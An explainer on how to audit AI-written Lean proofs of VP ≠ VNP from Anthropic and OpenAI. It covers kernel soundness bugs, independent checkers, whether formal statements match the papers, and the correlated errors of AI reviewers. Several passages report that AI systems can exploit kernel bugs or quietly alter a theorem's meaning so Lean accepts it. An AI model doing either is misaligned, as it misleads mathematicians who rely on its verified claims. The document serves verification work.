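The reader has to write the file `Audit.lean`, which takes two lines. `MainFile` and `finalTheorem` are placeholders for the names in the repository:

```lean
import MainFile
#print axioms finalTheorem
```

The first command downloads compiled Mathlib files from the official server. A reader who doesn't want to trust those files can skip the command and let `lake build` compile Mathlib from source, which takes much longer.

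Doing all this in a sandbox is sensible. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind Xena, used one for Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because code written by an AI could in theory delete his files. His own computer ran out of memory on the proof's 13 million lines, so he finished the build on a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB that Anthropic lent him.

The VP ≠ VNP formalization should need nothing like that. Faisal doesn't report how much time or memory the build took, but the code is about 3% as long as Mathlib, and the fastest of the newer kernels checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads. Line counts are a rough guide to checking time, since a single line can require a long calculation.

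Outsiders have already rechecked another proof from the same repository. On 2 December, Anthropic released a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes a rebuild with Anthropic's pinned versions. The three main theorems, traced through 55,855 definitions and theorems, depended only on the standard axioms. `leanchecker`, nanoda and a third kernel, lean4lean, all accepted the proof. These results don't carry over to VP ≠ VNP, whose lemmas and final theorems are different, but the same procedure would work there.

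### Bugs in the kernel

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. The dangerous ones are soundness bugs, which lead it to accept a proof of something false. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so one such proof could let Lean "prove" both VP ≠ VNP and VP = VNP.

In August 2026, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, published two postmortems on soundness bugs. The first, dated 1 August, covers bug 14576, and the second, dated 24 August, covers a wider search for such bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) cites both in explaining that AI agents have become very effective at finding vulnerabilities in Lean, including its kernel.

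A soundness bug in a kernel affects only the proofs that trigger it. A mathematician writing an ordinary proof is unlikely to trigger one by accident, but a system that tries thousands of variations until something passes is more likely to. In either case, the remedy is to check the finished proof with a kernel that doesn't have the bug.

Faisal doesn't report which Lean version Anthropic used for VP ≠ VNP. The release date, three months after the postmortems, doesn't show it either, because projects often stay on older versions. The invariant subspace proof, for example, came out in December with Lean 4.34.1, although Lean 4.35 had been available since October. The project's `lean-toolchain` file would show the version, but a proof checked with an affected version could still be correct, and a recent version could have undiscovered bugs, so replaying the proof with unrelated kernels is a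 better test. Faisal mentions one second checker and no replay with the kernels that Lean added in 4.35.

### The kernels in Lean 4.35

Lean 4.35 introduced the command `lake check`, which exports a project and rechecks it with `leanchecker` in a sandbox. `lake check --paranoid` adds four more kernels: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted, whereas the ordinary version might continue and give a wrong answer.

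Con-leche is the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof, under close supervision from Joachim Breitner at the Lean FRO. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A model assigns a set to each type and an element of that set to each expression of the type. The type `False`, which stands for a contradiction, is assigned the empty set. A proof of `False` would have to be assigned an element of the empty set, which has no elements, so con-leche cannot accept one.

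This excludes programming mistakes in con-leche's checking algorithm, provided that the consistency proof is correct and the set theory behind the model is consistent. The official kernel checked the proof, so a kernel bug could in principle have let a faulty one through. Some consistency assumption is unavoidable, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem Lean can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

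Con-leche also depends on Lean's compiler and on Lean's library for arithmetic with very large numbers. A bug in either could make con-leche give a wrong verdict even if its algorithm is correct. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron, then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that con-ron follows the same algorithm. De Moura considers it very unlikely that the Rust compiler has the same bug as Lean's, so a proof that passes both kernels has strong protection against this kind of error.

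Lean4lean is useful because it closely follows the official kernel, which is written in C++. A proof that Lean4lean is correct would therefore also be some evidence that the official kernel's design is sound. In October, de Moura expected that proof within a few months.

Agreement between kernels does not rule out every error. They all implement the same logic, so none of them would detect a contradiction in it. The set-theoretic model addresses that risk. Kernels that read the same export would also all be affected by any mistake in the program that produced it.

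### How much further the Riemann checks went

On 20 November, three days before the VP ≠ VNP release, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had written with Claude. It has 17.4 million lines, about 240 times as many as the VP ≠ VNP proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran outside checks on it with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and published the results the same day in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

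| Checker | Result on the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| `leanchecker` | accepted all 175,187 files |
| nanoda | accepted the export in about 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche | accepted 1,468,418 declarations in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | accepted all 175,187 files |

Lean4lean initially reached its step limit before finishing five of the files, which contain long calculations, and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. The con-leche and con-ron versions that came with Lean 4.36 didn't support one of the types in the proof, so they declined the whole proof, which is different from rejecting it. The con-leche result in the table comes from a newer version that handles the type. Two runs of the official kernel on the export were still going that evening. By 30 November, six checkers had accepted the proof, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's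 Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026).

Sutherland also looked for tampering outside the proof. The 8,322 compiled Mathlib files matched the official ones byte for byte. The environment contained 15 axioms, all from Lean's core, and the five main theorems used only the three standard ones.

The export is available for download, so anyone with about 100 GB of memory can check it with the kernels in Lean 4.36 without compiling the source. The original build used Lean 4.33.1, which shows that a project can use most of the newer checkers without upgrading Lean. An export of the VP ≠ VNP proof would be far smaller, and the same kernels could check it.

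Sutherland told NPR that nobody understands the Riemann proof, but that he is more confident in it than in any other proof he has seen. His confidence must come from the checkers, since the proof exists only in Lean. The VP ≠ VNP proof also has a 70-page paper, which mathematicians can check without Lean.

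## Whether the formal theorem says what the paper says

Lean's kernel checks a Lean proof against the Lean statement it is supposed to prove. It can't check whether that statement matches the paper's theorem, which is written in English with formulas. A second translation into Lean wouldn't solve this, because someone would still have to judge whether the new translation is faithful.

In the repository's README, Anthropic acknowledges the gap. According to Faisal, the README states that no human mathematician had checked the proof, no machine checks whether the formal statement matches the paper, and only AI readers had judged the match. 张 (2026) wrote in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* on 26 November that no mathematician had yet checked the whole proof by hand.

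Anthropic had made a similar disclosure in October, when it refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Novaknown quotes the README for that refutation: "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says". Anthropic kept the file with the formal statement short so that readers could compare it with the paper themselves, but according to an appendix to the paper, no person was known to have done so. Other instances of the models that wrote the Lean proof had reviewed it.

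Whether the Lean proof follows the paper's argument is a separate question. If the formal statement correctly expresses VP ≠ VNP, the result is true even if the paper's argument has a gap. A gap would still matter to someone trying to understand the proof or reuse a lemma from the paper that has no Lean counterpart.

*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to the written proof it accompanies. The paper also proves that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, a task harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. This rules out a perfect translator for all texts, but a person can still check one page of definitions.

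### Four questions about AI-written Lean code

Kevin Buzzard's Xena post of 12 November sets out four questions to ask about a Lean repository, especially one that an AI wrote: whether the Lean statement means the same as the theorem in the paper, whether the project builds without errors, whether the proof really proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists all four.

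The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers yes to the first three for the Riemann proof and rules out a kernel bug. The answers for VP ≠ VNP at its release were less complete:

| Question | Riemann hypothesis | VP ≠ VNP |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | Experts had vetted the statement in Mathlib | AI readers compared the statement with the paper |
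| Does the code compile? | Yes, as dozens of people confirmed | Yes, according to Anthropic |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two tools matched the theorem to Mathlib's statement | Mathlib has no statement to match |
| Does the proof rely on a kernel bug? | Several independent checkers accepted it | Anthropic runs one second checker |

Buzzard gives an example of a formal statement that doesn't match the intended theorem. It is a faulty Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. The code compiles, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and nobody can prove it with a sound kernel. A mistake is dangerous only if the faulty statement is still true, especially if it is easier to prove than the intended one.

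Such a mistake is harder to spot when a reader has more code to check. Buzzard mentions a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that takes over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The classification of finite simple groups, which AI agents from the company Axiom Math proved in Lean, takes about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. The definitions of circuits, VP and VNP can fit in fewer than fifty lines, as in the earlier illustration, though Anthropic's own versions may be longer.

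Buzzard thinks the existence of Axiom's proof is by far the strongest evidence that its statement is correct. The theorem lists all the finite simple groups, so if one of the definitions were wrong, a group would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. That reasoning is less reassuring for VP ≠ VNP, because many wrong definitions of VP or VNP would leave the theorem true and make it much easier to prove.

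Anyone with an ordinary computer can probably check that the project's 73,000 lines compile. Whether the project proves the stated theorem is a separate question, because a Lean file can define a statement without proving it, as Buzzard's example does. A repository could define VP ≠ VNP correctly in one file and prove a theorem with a similar name but a different meaning in another.

### Lean files that prove something else

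In October, OpenAI released Lean code for 290 of its results. Buzzard counts about 38 for which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of them is paper 194, which proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file, `DuttaDomain.lean`, is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never said that the file contained more. It seems to Buzzard that OpenAI published the code while some formalizations were unfinished.

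OpenAI's refutation of ETH has a smaller mismatch, which the company documents in its own notes on the scope of the Lean code. The hypothesis implies that the logic problem 3-SAT with n variables takes time that grows exponentially in n. Novaknown gives the two running times:

- in the paper, 2^O(n·log log n / √(log n));
- in Lean, 2^O(n·(log log n)² / √(log n)).

The extra factor of log log n makes the Lean theorem weaker. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constants set to 1, the paper's running time stays below 2ⁿ once n exceeds 2¹⁶, or 65,536. The Lean version's running time stays below 2ⁿ only once n exceeds 2^65536. Both bounds still refute ETH, because the exponent divided by n tends to zero as n grows.

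Both companies' ETH proofs had another mismatch. The papers measured time on a model of an ordinary computer, while the Lean code used a more theoretical machine. Carlos Toledo, an independent researcher whose tools Claude helped write, pointed this out on the day of the release. On 6 November, he reported Lean checks that resolved the mismatch. Toledo still describes the match between the Lean definition of ETH and the textbook one as "a reading, not a theorem". Another volunteer, Totó Busnello, read both formal statements but did not compare them with the papers.

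Statements can also be wrong before anyone tries to prove them. In October 2025, Andrew Yang quoted on the Lean community's chat from a paper that used a Lean statement of one of Paul Erdős's problems from Formal Conjectures, a public collection of open problems written in Lean. The statement turned out to be "incorrect for a subtle reason".

A deviation from the paper matters only if the formal theorem no longer implies the result that people want to use. A corollary can't replace the main theorem, and a wrong statement may be worthless, but the weaker running time in OpenAI's ETH proof is enough for its purpose. Aaronson expects critics of the VP ≠ VNP proof to seize on small deviations as well as on unused code. Even if the Lean code left out approximating circuits, for example, VP ≠ VNP would still follow.

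### Lemmas that test the definitions

Besides reading a definition, one can test it by proving facts that should follow from it. A reviewer at the security company zkSecurity did something similar with a Lean formalization of a cryptography paper. The reviewer thought the only remaining source of error was a mismatch between the Lean statements and the paper. The formalization also proved that the protocol always accepts an honest participant. This was not the paper's main topic, but it gave the reviewer some confidence in the definitions.

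Suppose the formal theorem gives a family that is in the Lean version of VNP but not in the Lean version of VP. This implies VP ≠ VNP as long as the Lean VP includes everything in the real VP and the Lean VNP includes nothing outside the real VNP. The most dangerous mistakes therefore make the Lean VP too small or the Lean VNP too large. Four standard facts can help expose them.

Trying to prove that the determinant is in VP would expose several definitions of VP that are too small. If the definition doesn't allow constants, circuits over the rational numbers can't compute even the 2×2 determinant ad − bc, because adding and multiplying variables never produces a negative coefficient. If the definition uses trees instead of circuits, the usual trees for the determinant are too large. Anyone attempting the proof would get stuck and have a reason to recheck the definition.

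Checking that the determinant is in the formalized VP doesn't rule out a definition that leaves out other families. For example, a formalization could mistakenly define VP as the families obtained by substitution from determinants of polynomial size. The determinant would belong to this class, although the class may be smaller than VP.

**The permanent is complete for VNP.** This lemma is a test of whether the formal definition of VNP is too broad. If a missing bound let VNP contain polynomials with 2ⁿ arbitrary coefficients, the lemma would be false, because an M×M permanent has M² entries and substituting into it can introduce at most M² constants. Permanents of polynomial size therefore could not produce all of those polynomials.

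The lemma must exclude fields of characteristic 2, where the permanent is in VP, so its completeness would contradict the main theorem. For those fields, the test can use the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial instead.

**The permanent is in VNP.** This lemma guards against a definition that makes VNP too small. For example, if the definition allowed only about log n extra variables, the sum would have polynomially many terms, so a VP circuit could add them all and VNP would equal VP. Lean's acceptance of the main theorem already rules out that particular mistake. But together with completeness, the lemma characterizes VNP outside characteristic 2 as the families obtained from polynomial-size permanents by substitution.

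**VP is contained in VNP.** Proving this lemma would catch a definition of VP that omits the degree bound while the definition of VNP keeps one. That mistake would make the theorem trivially true if it only says that the two classes are different sets.

If the Lean code defines VNP in terms of VP, a missing degree bound affects both classes and VP ⊆ VNP still holds, so proving that containment would not reveal the mistake. Negative tests can catch such mistakes. For example, one can prove that x^(2ⁿ) is outside VP, or that x₁, treated as a polynomial in 2ⁿ variables, is outside both classes. Another short test is to prove that x² needs at least one gate over the two-element field. This test fails if circuits only have to match a polynomial's values, because x and x² have the same values on that field.

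Faisal does not list the lemmas in Anthropic's repository, but the main theorem requires some of them. If the proof uses an explicit hard family, the code has to prove that this family is in VNP. The permanent can't be that family in characteristic 2, but the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial could be for every field, so the code doesn't strictly need to prove that the permanent is in VNP. It does need to prove that VP is contained in VNP if it states the result as a strict inclusion.

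The separation does not need the determinant to be in VP. The paper's consequence for writing permanents as determinants does, but the Lean code may leave that consequence out. The separation also does not need completeness, given a direct lower bound for the hard family, although Claude's proof of that bound may use completeness, as diagonalization arguments often do.

Anyone could write the missing tests in a separate project that imports Anthropic's code. The negative tests should be short, because they mostly compare degrees or count variables. The determinant test would take more work, because it requires building Berkowitz's algorithm as a circuit and proving that the circuit computes the determinant for every n. The completeness test would require formalizing Valiant's construction, including the gadget that couples two arrows.

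### The gate bound is easier to audit

A reader can avoid most of these definitions by looking at the lower bound for the permanent instead. With the earlier definitions of `Circuit` and `perPoly`, it could look like this:

```lean
-- An illustration, not code from Anthropic's development
theorem permanent_bound (K : Type) [Field K] (h : (2 : K) ≠ 0) :
    ∃ c : ℝ, 0 < c ∧ ∃ M : ℕ, ∀ m ≥ M, ∀ circ : Circuit K (m * m),
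      circ.poly = rename finProdFinEquiv (perPoly K m) →
      (m : ℝ) ^ (c * (Real.logb 2 m) ^ (1/3 : ℝ)) < (circ.size : ℝ) := by
  sorry
```

The formal theorem is that, for all sufficiently large m, every circuit that computes the m×m permanent has more gates than the bound. Its statement depends on the definitions of circuits, the polynomials they compute, their size, and the permanent, which comes from Mathlib. Families, degree bounds, VP, VNP and the sum over extra variables do not appear in the statement, so mistakes in their definitions can't affect it.

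If Lean circuits are more powerful than textbook circuits, the lower bound is only stronger, so it is enough to check that a Lean circuit can do everything a textbook circuit can with about the same number of gates. A quick test is to compute x^1024 with ten gates, which is possible only if circuits can reuse results.

`rename finProdFinEquiv` numbers the matrix positions from 0 to m² − 1, because `Circuit` numbers its variables. If two positions got the same number, the polynomial could change. For example, giving position (i,j) the number i + j, with rows and columns counted from 0, would turn the 2×2 permanent ad + bc into x₀x₂ + x₁². Mathlib's `finProdFinEquiv` is a one-to-one correspondence, so each position gets a different number.

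The hypothesis `h` excludes fields of characteristic 2, where the permanent has small circuits and the theorem would be false. Those fields need a separate theorem, which would replace the permanent with the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial and drop `h`.

VP ≠ VNP follows from this bound, the textbook fact that the permanent is in VNP, and a short calculation showing that the bound exceeds every polynomial. The fact and the calculation are both easy to check on paper, so a reader who accepts the gate bound doesn't have to trust the Lean definitions of VP and VNP.

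### Comparing a proof with a trusted statement

Comparator, Böving's checker for potentially hostile Lean code, can confirm that a project proves a particular statement. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user supplies a challenge file, a solution file, the names of the theorems and a list of permitted axioms. The challenge file contains the trusted statement, and its proof can be `sorry`, according to ecosyste.ms' *Comparator*. The code for `permanent_bound` above has the right form for the theorem in a challenge file, but the file would also need the definitions of `Circuit` and `perPoly`.

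Comparator works on exported Lean expressions, so harmless rearrangements don't matter. Comparing the text of the two files would not work well, because a solution can reorder parts of the problem file and add lemmas, as in a DeepMind example that a Lean user named Nehal raised on the community's chat.

Reservoir's *SafeVerify* describes another tool, which checks a submitted file against a specification. The tool guards against extra axioms, faulty proof instructions and programs that tamper with Lean's environment. Websites that accept Lean code from strangers use it to check submissions.

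In one of the files that every kernel accepted, Sonny proved 2 + 2 = 5 by redefining the plus sign. Either tool would catch this if the trusted statement used the ordinary plus sign, because the two statements would not match. But if the person writing the challenge copied the altered plus sign without noticing, the statements would match and neither tool would catch the change. Rute warns more generally that the target in a challenge file can itself be a wrong formalization.

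The Next Web reports that the trusted statement of Fermat's Last Theorem came from Mathlib, and that a comparator confirmed Anthropic's theorem matched it. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was also in Mathlib before anyone had proved it. The Lean community wrote a challenge file that imported only Mathlib, and both comparator and con-leche's `--compare` mode confirmed the match. In Sutherland's checks, con-leche matched all five of the project's main theorems to a challenge.

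Mathlib has no definitions of circuits, VP or VNP, so a challenge for this theorem has to include them. The easiest way to do this is to copy Anthropic's definitions into a short file and have a person read that file. Comparator can then check that the theorem in the 324-file project is the one in the short file, so the person doesn't have to search the rest of the project for something that changes the theorem's meaning.

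An expert could also write the definitions independently. Comparator would then report a mismatch even if the two versions were equivalent, because it checks whether definitions are identical. The expert would first have to prove a theorem connecting the two versions.

For the gate bound, this means converting every circuit of the expert's type into one of Anthropic's type that computes the same polynomial. Suppose Anthropic's size counted the output as an extra gate and the expert's did not. A circuit with s gates would then convert into one of size s + 1, so a lower bound of B for Anthropic's circuits would give B − 1 for the expert's. The bound would still hold with a slightly smaller c. Lean can check the conversion, and comparator can then match the converted theorem to the expert's challenge. This would be stronger evidence than reading Anthropic's definitions, because a mistake in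 them would go unnoticed only if the expert's definitions shared it.

### Whether AI readers are enough

AI readers are well suited to a statement this short. A model can examine fifty lines many times with different instructions and look for a counterexample to each definition. It can also write the test lemmas above and have Lean check the proofs, so that others can verify part of its judgment. Human readers make mistakes too, and the wrong statement in Formal Conjectures was already public when the paper's authors found the problem.

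However, the readers' errors may not be independent. If ten readers each independently have a one in ten chance of missing a mistake, all ten will miss it only once in ten billion cases. But if one mistake in twenty comes from a misunderstanding that all ten share, the chance that they all miss a mistake is at least one in twenty, and adding more readers who share the misunderstanding won't bring it below that.

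The risk is greater when the same model has written both the paper and the Lean code. If it misunderstands a convention, it can make the same mistake in both, and another instance comparing the two would find that they agree. Bastounis and colleagues also warn that an AI can change the meaning of a statement to get a version that Lean accepts. Checking with models from other companies would make shared mistakes less likely, though those models were trained on much of the same literature. One could estimate how reliable the readers are by planting mistakes in the definitions, such as replacing circuits with trees, and counting how many they find.

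Buzzard notes that a mathematician who knows Lean can usually check easily whether a formal statement matches the paper. For VP ≠ VNP, the reader should ideally also know enough algebraic complexity to notice a missing degree bound. They could start by reading the gate bound and the few definitions it uses, and let Lean's kernel check the other tens of thousands of lines.

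## OpenAI's separate proof and what outside experts have found

OpenAI published its own proof of VP ≠ VNP 3 hours and 47 minutes after Anthropic, according to 新智元. The paper lists OpenAI as its only author and credits an unnamed internal model. In its update log, OpenAI says it had the result on 6 November, more than two weeks before either release, but it offers no evidence. In its README, OpenAI leaves it to mathematicians to decide who was first.

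OpenAI's proof is a better check on Anthropic's if it wasn't copied, and OpenAI is unlikely to have copied Anthropic's proof in under four hours. At the pace of Anthropic's Fermat run, OpenAI's 440,000 lines of Lean would have taken about nine hours to write. OpenAI also proved a weaker bound than Anthropic did, which would be odd if it had copied the proof.

### A slightly weaker bound

OpenAI's lower bound for circuits that compute the m×m permanent is 2^Ω((log m)^(5/4)). Written out, this means

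size > m^(c·(log m)^(1/4))

for some positive constant c and all sufficiently large m. Anthropic's bound has 1/3 where OpenAI's has 1/4. The exponent of m grows without limit in both, so either bound is enough to separate VP from VNP wherever the permanent is VNP-complete. OpenAI's needs much larger matrices to pass a given power of m. With c = 1 in both bounds, the thresholds are:

| Power to beat | Anthropic: m must exceed | OpenAI: m must exceed |
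|---|---|---|
| m² | 2⁸ | 2¹⁶ |
| m³ | 2²⁷ | 2⁸¹ |
| m⁴ | 2⁶⁴ | 2²⁵⁶ |
| m¹⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ |

OpenAI's bound passes the old record of m²·log m at about m = 10 million, while Anthropic's passes it at 4,450. Different constants could reverse the order. For example, if OpenAI's c were twice Anthropic's, OpenAI's bound would be larger for every m up to 2⁴⁰⁹⁶.

For large enough m, Anthropic's bound implies OpenAI's, but not the reverse. If Anthropic's proof turned out to have an error, VP ≠ VNP would still follow from OpenAI's proof, but the exponent 4/3 would not follow from this OpenAI paper. It might follow from the still larger bound that OpenAI released a day later.

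OpenAI's proof may also cover fewer fields. Aaronson says both bounds for the permanent hold over all fields except those of characteristic 2. Anthropic handles characteristic 2 with the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial, but neither Aaronson nor 新智元 reports whether OpenAI's proof covers that case.

Both bounds also imply a minimum size for any determinant that expresses the permanent of an m × m matrix. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on Fortnow's website, lists a paper proving a cubic lower bound among those OpenAI had released by 7 October. This improved on the earlier bound of m²/2. By the fourth-root calculation in the section on the argument, Anthropic's result exceeds m³ only when log m exceeds (12/c)³. For c = 1, the matrix would need more than 2¹⁷²⁸ rows, so the cubic bound is stronger at any practical size.

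OpenAI's paper extends its new bound to approximating circuits, but its Lean code covers only ordinary ones. OpenAI warned in its October README that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The extension therefore needs careful human review more than the rest of the paper does.

### How similar the two arguments are

Aaronson thought the techniques in the two papers looked similar, "from what little I understand so far". Both papers shorten a computation before a final diagonalization. 新智元 describes the routes as different. 张 reports that the proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps, which is consistent with both accounts. The exponents in the two papers differ, so at least one estimate must differ too.

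Neither proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory. 新智元 adds that, after about two decades of work on the programme, researchers proved that the tool it originally relied on could not give a bound larger than every polynomial.

Two pen-and-paper proofs that share ideas could also share a mistake, such as a false lemma from the same older article. Lean makes this much less likely because each project has to prove every lemma it uses.

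OpenAI's Lean code has almost 15,000 lines for each page of its paper, far more than Anthropic's. The paper may leave more steps to the reader, or the code may be more long-winded.

### Whether the two formal theorems mean the same thing

If OpenAI's formal statement is correct, VP ≠ VNP is true even if Anthropic made a mistake in its definitions. OpenAI's proof is therefore strong evidence for the theorem, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic's definitions are right, because a faulty version of VP ≠ VNP can also be true.

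If Anthropic had defined VP with trees instead of circuits, for example, its result would be weaker but would not conflict with OpenAI's theorem. To find the mistake, someone would have to compare the definitions, which neither Aaronson nor 新智元 does.

Lean can check such a comparison. The following theorem shows what one would have to prove to get from one company's result to the other's:

```lean
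-- An illustration, not code from either company
theorem transfer {F : Type} {VP₁ VNP₁ VP₂ VNP₂ : F → Prop}
    (h : ∃ f, VNP₁ f ∧ ¬ VP₁ f)
    (hVNP : ∀ f, VNP₁ f → VNP₂ f)
    (hVP : ∀ f, VP₂ f → VP₁ f) :
    ∃ f, VNP₂ f ∧ ¬ VP₂ f := by
  obtain ⟨f, hf, hn⟩ := h
  exact ⟨f, hVNP f hf, fun h2 => hn (hVP f h2)⟩
```

Here `F` is the type of families, `VP₁` and `VNP₁` are one company's classes, and `VP₂` and `VNP₂` are the other's. The hypothesis `h` is the theorem already proved, that some family is in `VNP₁` but not in `VP₁`. If everything in `VNP₁` is also in `VNP₂`, and everything in `VP₂` is also in `VP₁`, then that family is in `VNP₂` but not in `VP₂`.

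The way to test Anthropic's definitions is to try to derive OpenAI's theorem from Anthropic's. If Anthropic had mistakenly used trees where OpenAI used circuits, `hVP` would require a proof that every family with small circuits also has small trees. Nobody knows how to prove that, so the attempt would fail and reveal the difference. Deriving Anthropic's theorem from OpenAI's would not reveal the mistake, because a tree is a special kind of circuit and the proof would go through.

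The two projects are hard to combine because each pins its own versions of Lean and Mathlib, and a single project can use only one version of each. The easiest solution is probably to copy both sets of definitions, without the proofs, into a new file and write the conversions there. If the companies represent families of polynomials differently, for instance if one uses numbered variables and the other named variables, the file also has to translate between the two.

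Even a complete proof that the definitions are equivalent would leave some risk, because both models could have made the same mistake. This risk would be smaller if the definitions looked different, for example because the companies had used different textbook versions of the degree condition, than if the two files were nearly identical and might come from the same template.

### What complexity theorists have said

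The first experts to comment wrote mostly about the theorem's importance. Fortnow called it "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year" on the blog Computational Complexity. He had read enough of Anthropic's paper to outline its method, but he doesn't say he checked the proof or the Lean code.

Fortnow also gives an example of why algebraic circuits may be much weaker than Boolean ones. A program can quickly test whether a VP circuit computes a nonzero polynomial by substituting random numbers for the variables. The nonzero polynomial x² − y, for example, gives 0 only when y equals x², which is rare if the numbers come from a large enough range. The corresponding question for Boolean circuits is whether any input makes the output true, and this is NP-complete even for circuits with two layers of AND and OR gates.

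张 relays comments on the proofs that three British researchers gave to *New Scientist*. Tom Gur of Cambridge said the advance went far beyond earlier mathematical techniques, though how widely the new tools apply needs more study. Varun Kanade of Oxford said that solving P versus NP would still take new methods. Ben Livshits of Imperial College London commented on AI's ability to do research-level mathematics and theoretical computer science. In 张's account, none of the three describes checking either proof.

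Aaronson goes furthest in accepting the results. He considers the Lean proofs a higher standard of certification than journals normally require. On 25 November, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he wrote that his "working assumption" was that any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he learns otherwise. He based this on the companies' record with Lean and had not worked through the arguments. He expects it may take years to understand the new solutions.

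Fortnow considers P versus NP far out of reach, but on 25 November Aaronson felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". 新智元 reports that Aaronson had told an interviewer shortly before the release that a superpolynomial lower bound for the permanent would make him take that possibility more seriously.

Experts need more organization to check a proof than to comment on it. For the two companies' October refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, OpenAI recruited three academics to run a human review. Novaknown reports that they took no payment and signed no confidentiality agreement, and describes theirs as the only organized human review. In a similar group for VP ≠ VNP, complexity theorists could read the definitions and the papers while Lean experts rebuild the code.

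Lean experts already had a backlog when the proofs came out. On 12 November, Buzzard wrote on Xena that nobody had yet systematically tested the Lean code from OpenAI's October release.

### Outside machine checks

In *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, miho (2026) writes that Anthropic's proof has passed an external check by three independently implemented verification systems, which is more than the other reports claim about the Lean code. This is weak evidence, because the item is a reader's contribution to the Czech technology site Root.cz that doesn't name the systems or the people who ran them and links to no results. If the claim is right, a kernel bug is a much less likely source of error than it was at the release. According to miho, there is no public record of a full check by human mathematicians.

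Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) documents a thorough outside check of OpenAI's proof about the exponent of matrix multiplication. It describes a rebuild of the 592 Lean files behind one of the proof's theorems. `leanchecker` and nanoda both accepted the result, which contains 95,910 declarations, while OpenAI's own repository still listed the formalization as "unchecked".

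That theorem is a lower bound on the size of certain networks that test whether all the entries in a list are different. The auditors also wrote two Lean proofs of their own about OpenAI's definition of a network:

- They showed how to convert any Boolean circuit whose gates have two inputs into such a network, which allows a lower bound for networks to carry over to circuits.
- They built networks of polynomial size that solve the problem. Without an example like this, a lower bound could be true simply because no network solves the problem at all.

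Anthropic's bound for the permanent could be empty for the same reason. If a mistake in the definition of a circuit made the permanent impossible to compute, the bound would hold trivially, because no circuit would compute it. A circuit of any size that computes the m×m permanent, given for each m, would rule this out. One such circuit computes all m! products with m! · (m − 1) multiplications and adds them with another m! − 1 gates, for a total of m · m! − 1, or 17 gates for the 3×3 permanent. An outsider could define this circuit with Anthropic's types and have Lean check that it computes the permanent.

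### Later work and registration

People who build on a definition also test it, because a mistake in it often blocks the next proof. A possible example is *bss-permanent-separations*, a repository by the GitHub user samueleverett01 that offers three separations of complexity classes "via the permanent", with Lean proofs. AI wrote most of the repository. The separations are in the Blum–Shub–Smale model, in which a machine can add, multiply or compare two real numbers exactly in one step. One separation is NP_R ≠ PAR_R. NP_R contains the problems whose solutions such a machine can check in polynomial time, and PAR_R contains those that a large number of processors can solve in polynomial time by working in parallel.

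A simpler case shows how a lower bound for circuits can apply to these machines. Suppose a machine decides in polynomial time whether a number y equals the permanent of a matrix A. For a typical pair with y = per(A), a tiny change to y must change the machine's answer, so it must change the result of one of the machine's comparisons with 0. The quantity compared at that step is then a polynomial that vanishes whenever y = per(A), so it is a multiple of y − per(A). The machine's steps up to that comparison give a small circuit for this multiple.

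Going from the multiple back to the permanent is harder because the multiple can have very high degree. A known method for extracting the factor gives an approximating circuit for the permanent. A Lean proof along these lines would therefore need the lower bound for approximating circuits, which OpenAI's code leaves out.

It is unclear from the repository's description whether its Lean code imports Anthropic's. If the project uses Anthropic's code as a package, its `lake-manifest.json` will list it, though the author could also have copied the files. An import would be a useful test of Anthropic's definitions, because the author would have to turn the steps of a machine into one of Anthropic's circuits, and that would be harder if the definition made circuits too weak. If the repository assumes the lower bound as a hypothesis about its own circuits, it doesn't test Anthropic's definitions.

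People who later build on a theorem also need to know exactly which version they are using. Palomar, a public registry of Lean-verified results, stores its entries as immutable, machine-readable records. Neither 新智元 nor miho mentions an entry for VP ≠ VNP.
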